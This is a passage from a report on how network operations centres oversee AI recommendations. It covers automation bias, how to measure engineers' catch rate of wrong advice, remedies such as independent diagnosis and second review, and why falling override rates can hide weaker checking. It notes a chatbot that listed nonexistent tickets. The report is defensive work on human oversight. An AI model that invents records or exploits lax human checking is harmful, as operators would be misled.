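These ratings cover only 9.7% of the chatbot's 4,007 replies, and engineers chose which ones to rate. A positive rating has the same weakness as an approval, because an engineer who believed a wrong answer could rate it as helpful. Some errors were easy to believe. The chatbot assumed that a router ran a different operating system and wrote the wrong configuration for it. When asked for an organisation's tickets, it listed tickets that didn't exist. Nakamura and Eguchi describe errors that somebody noticed but did not measure how many went unnoticed.

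The vendor specialists had received only written material about the chatbot, while the other groups had heard an explanation of how it worked. Nakamura and Eguchi think this explains the low ratings from the specialists, who tended to ask for things the chatbot couldn't do. The specialists also knew their own products well, so they may have been better at recognising wrong answers. A test with known errors could have distinguished between these explanations.

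*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. An AI agent commented on each new ticket, and later also suggested changes to the written procedures. The average time to resolve alarm tickets fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, but in the second phase it rose from 1 day to 8.8 within a week. The study had no control group, and D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect resolution time. Their other measures were the number of procedure updates and statistics about the text, which can't show whether engineers caught bad suggestions.

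No study of network engineers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported a catch rate.

### Evidence from other fields

Automation bias has appeared in many kinds of work, from aviation to medical diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The first finding supports keeping the override form short.

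Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. All four involved experts on tasks that suited their work. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The effect was much weaker where experts did a real task from their own job, the setting closest to a NOC.

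Wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI system's label were wrong on 66% of the questions that the system got wrong, and online workers were wrong on 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions, so the wrong advice caused errors beyond those due to the questions' difficulty.

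*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation when it isn't appropriate, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because other pressures also affect what people do. A tired engineer may approve a recommendation without trusting it, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace measuring how often operators catch wrong recommendations.

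Appropriate trust also has to vary with the software's ability. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows the level of ability, and "functional specificity" for how well people distinguish among the system's functions. An operator can check its records for both. If the software's recommendations are right 95% of the time for dirty connectors but only 60% of the time for failing power supplies, and engineers accept 94% of each, the engineers are not distinguishing between the two.

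The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations, so that different tasks are comparable:

| Comparison | Average effect |
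|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In experiments with the same design, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the system was again 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

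This finding suggests that a NOC can't assume human approval will improve a system that already outperforms its staff, but it doesn't settle whether approval is worthwhile. In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options and were scored on their average performance. A network engineer can also collect more data, postpone the decision or call the site, and may be there mainly to prevent one disastrous restart a year. An engineer and a system together could be slightly less accurate on average than the system alone and still be the better choice if they avoid the worst outcomes.

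### Remedies and their costs

Asking engineers for their own diagnosis first, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, is one of the better-supported remedies. It also records what the engineer would have done alone, but it does not always work. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made a first estimate, then switched sides 67 times after seeing the advice, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. The design of the prompt also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people think about an AI system's plan for a writing task. Users prompted about the plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than those given a "what if" exercise, and no other difference in over-reliance was significant. An independent diagnosis also takes time, so this approach needs predictions with a long lead time.

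Adding a second reviewer should catch more errors. If two engineers each catch 30% independently, together they catch 51%, although wrongful rejections also double to about 4%. The gain shrinks if the second engineer sees the first one's approval and checks less carefully. If the second caught only 10% of what the first had missed, the total would be 37%. The studies described here did not test second review in a NOC. Zhao and colleagues note a similar limit in software, where having a panel of agents vote on a diagnosis reduces shared errors but does not remove them. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer is therefore worth the small inconvenience.

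Rotating engineers between approving recommendations and diagnosing faults themselves could help if people become complacent after a long run of correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), on military decision-making, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Rotation would also preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared engineers would lose. These benefits are inferred, because neither work tested rotation. A drawback is that newly rotated engineers know less about the equipment and the software's usual mistakes.

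Sending engineers fewer approval requests gives them more time for each one, but they must then catch a much larger share of the errors they see to match their previous total. Suppose they used to review all 1,000 recommendations and catch 30 of the 100 wrong ones. The operator now lets the software handle 800 alone, including 40 that are wrong. Engineers review the other 200 and must catch 30 of the 60 errors there to do as well as before. The change still makes sense if the 40 unchecked errors are harmless and the other 60 are not. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better than people. However, only three of the experiments they reviewed had divided the work in advance, and the average gain was small and could have been due to chance.

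Training staff and showing the software's confidence are also common suggestions, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that their benefits have been inconsistent. An operator can test any of these remedies on replayed incidents before changing how the NOC works.

### When engineers override the software less often

Suppose engineers reject 5% of recommendations in the first year, as in the worked example, and 2.8% in the second. Managers may take this as a sign that the software has improved. It could equally mean that engineers have stopped checking:

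| Per 1,000 recommendations | First year | Better software | Weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| Right ones rejected | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **2.8%** | **2.8%** |
| Catch rate | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Errors among accepted | 7.4% | 1.4% | 8.8% |

The catch rate distinguishes better software from less careful checking, provided that the operator measures it on planted or replayed errors of the same difficulty each year. Errors from live work are not a fair comparison because better software may have stopped making the obvious mistakes. The remaining errors would be harder to spot, so the catch rate could fall even if engineers check as carefully as before. The test also needs new incidents each time, because engineers will remember the old ones.

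To measure how much the software itself has improved, the operator needs the share of recommendations that were wrong, judged from inspections and hold-out groups, rather than the catch rate. The software can improve while the catch rate falls, since Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people check less when software is more accurate. If errors fell to 20 per 1,000 and the catch rate to 10%, engineers would accept 18 wrong recommendations instead of 70. Customers would be better off that year, but the NOC would be less prepared for a bad software update that brought back the old error rate.
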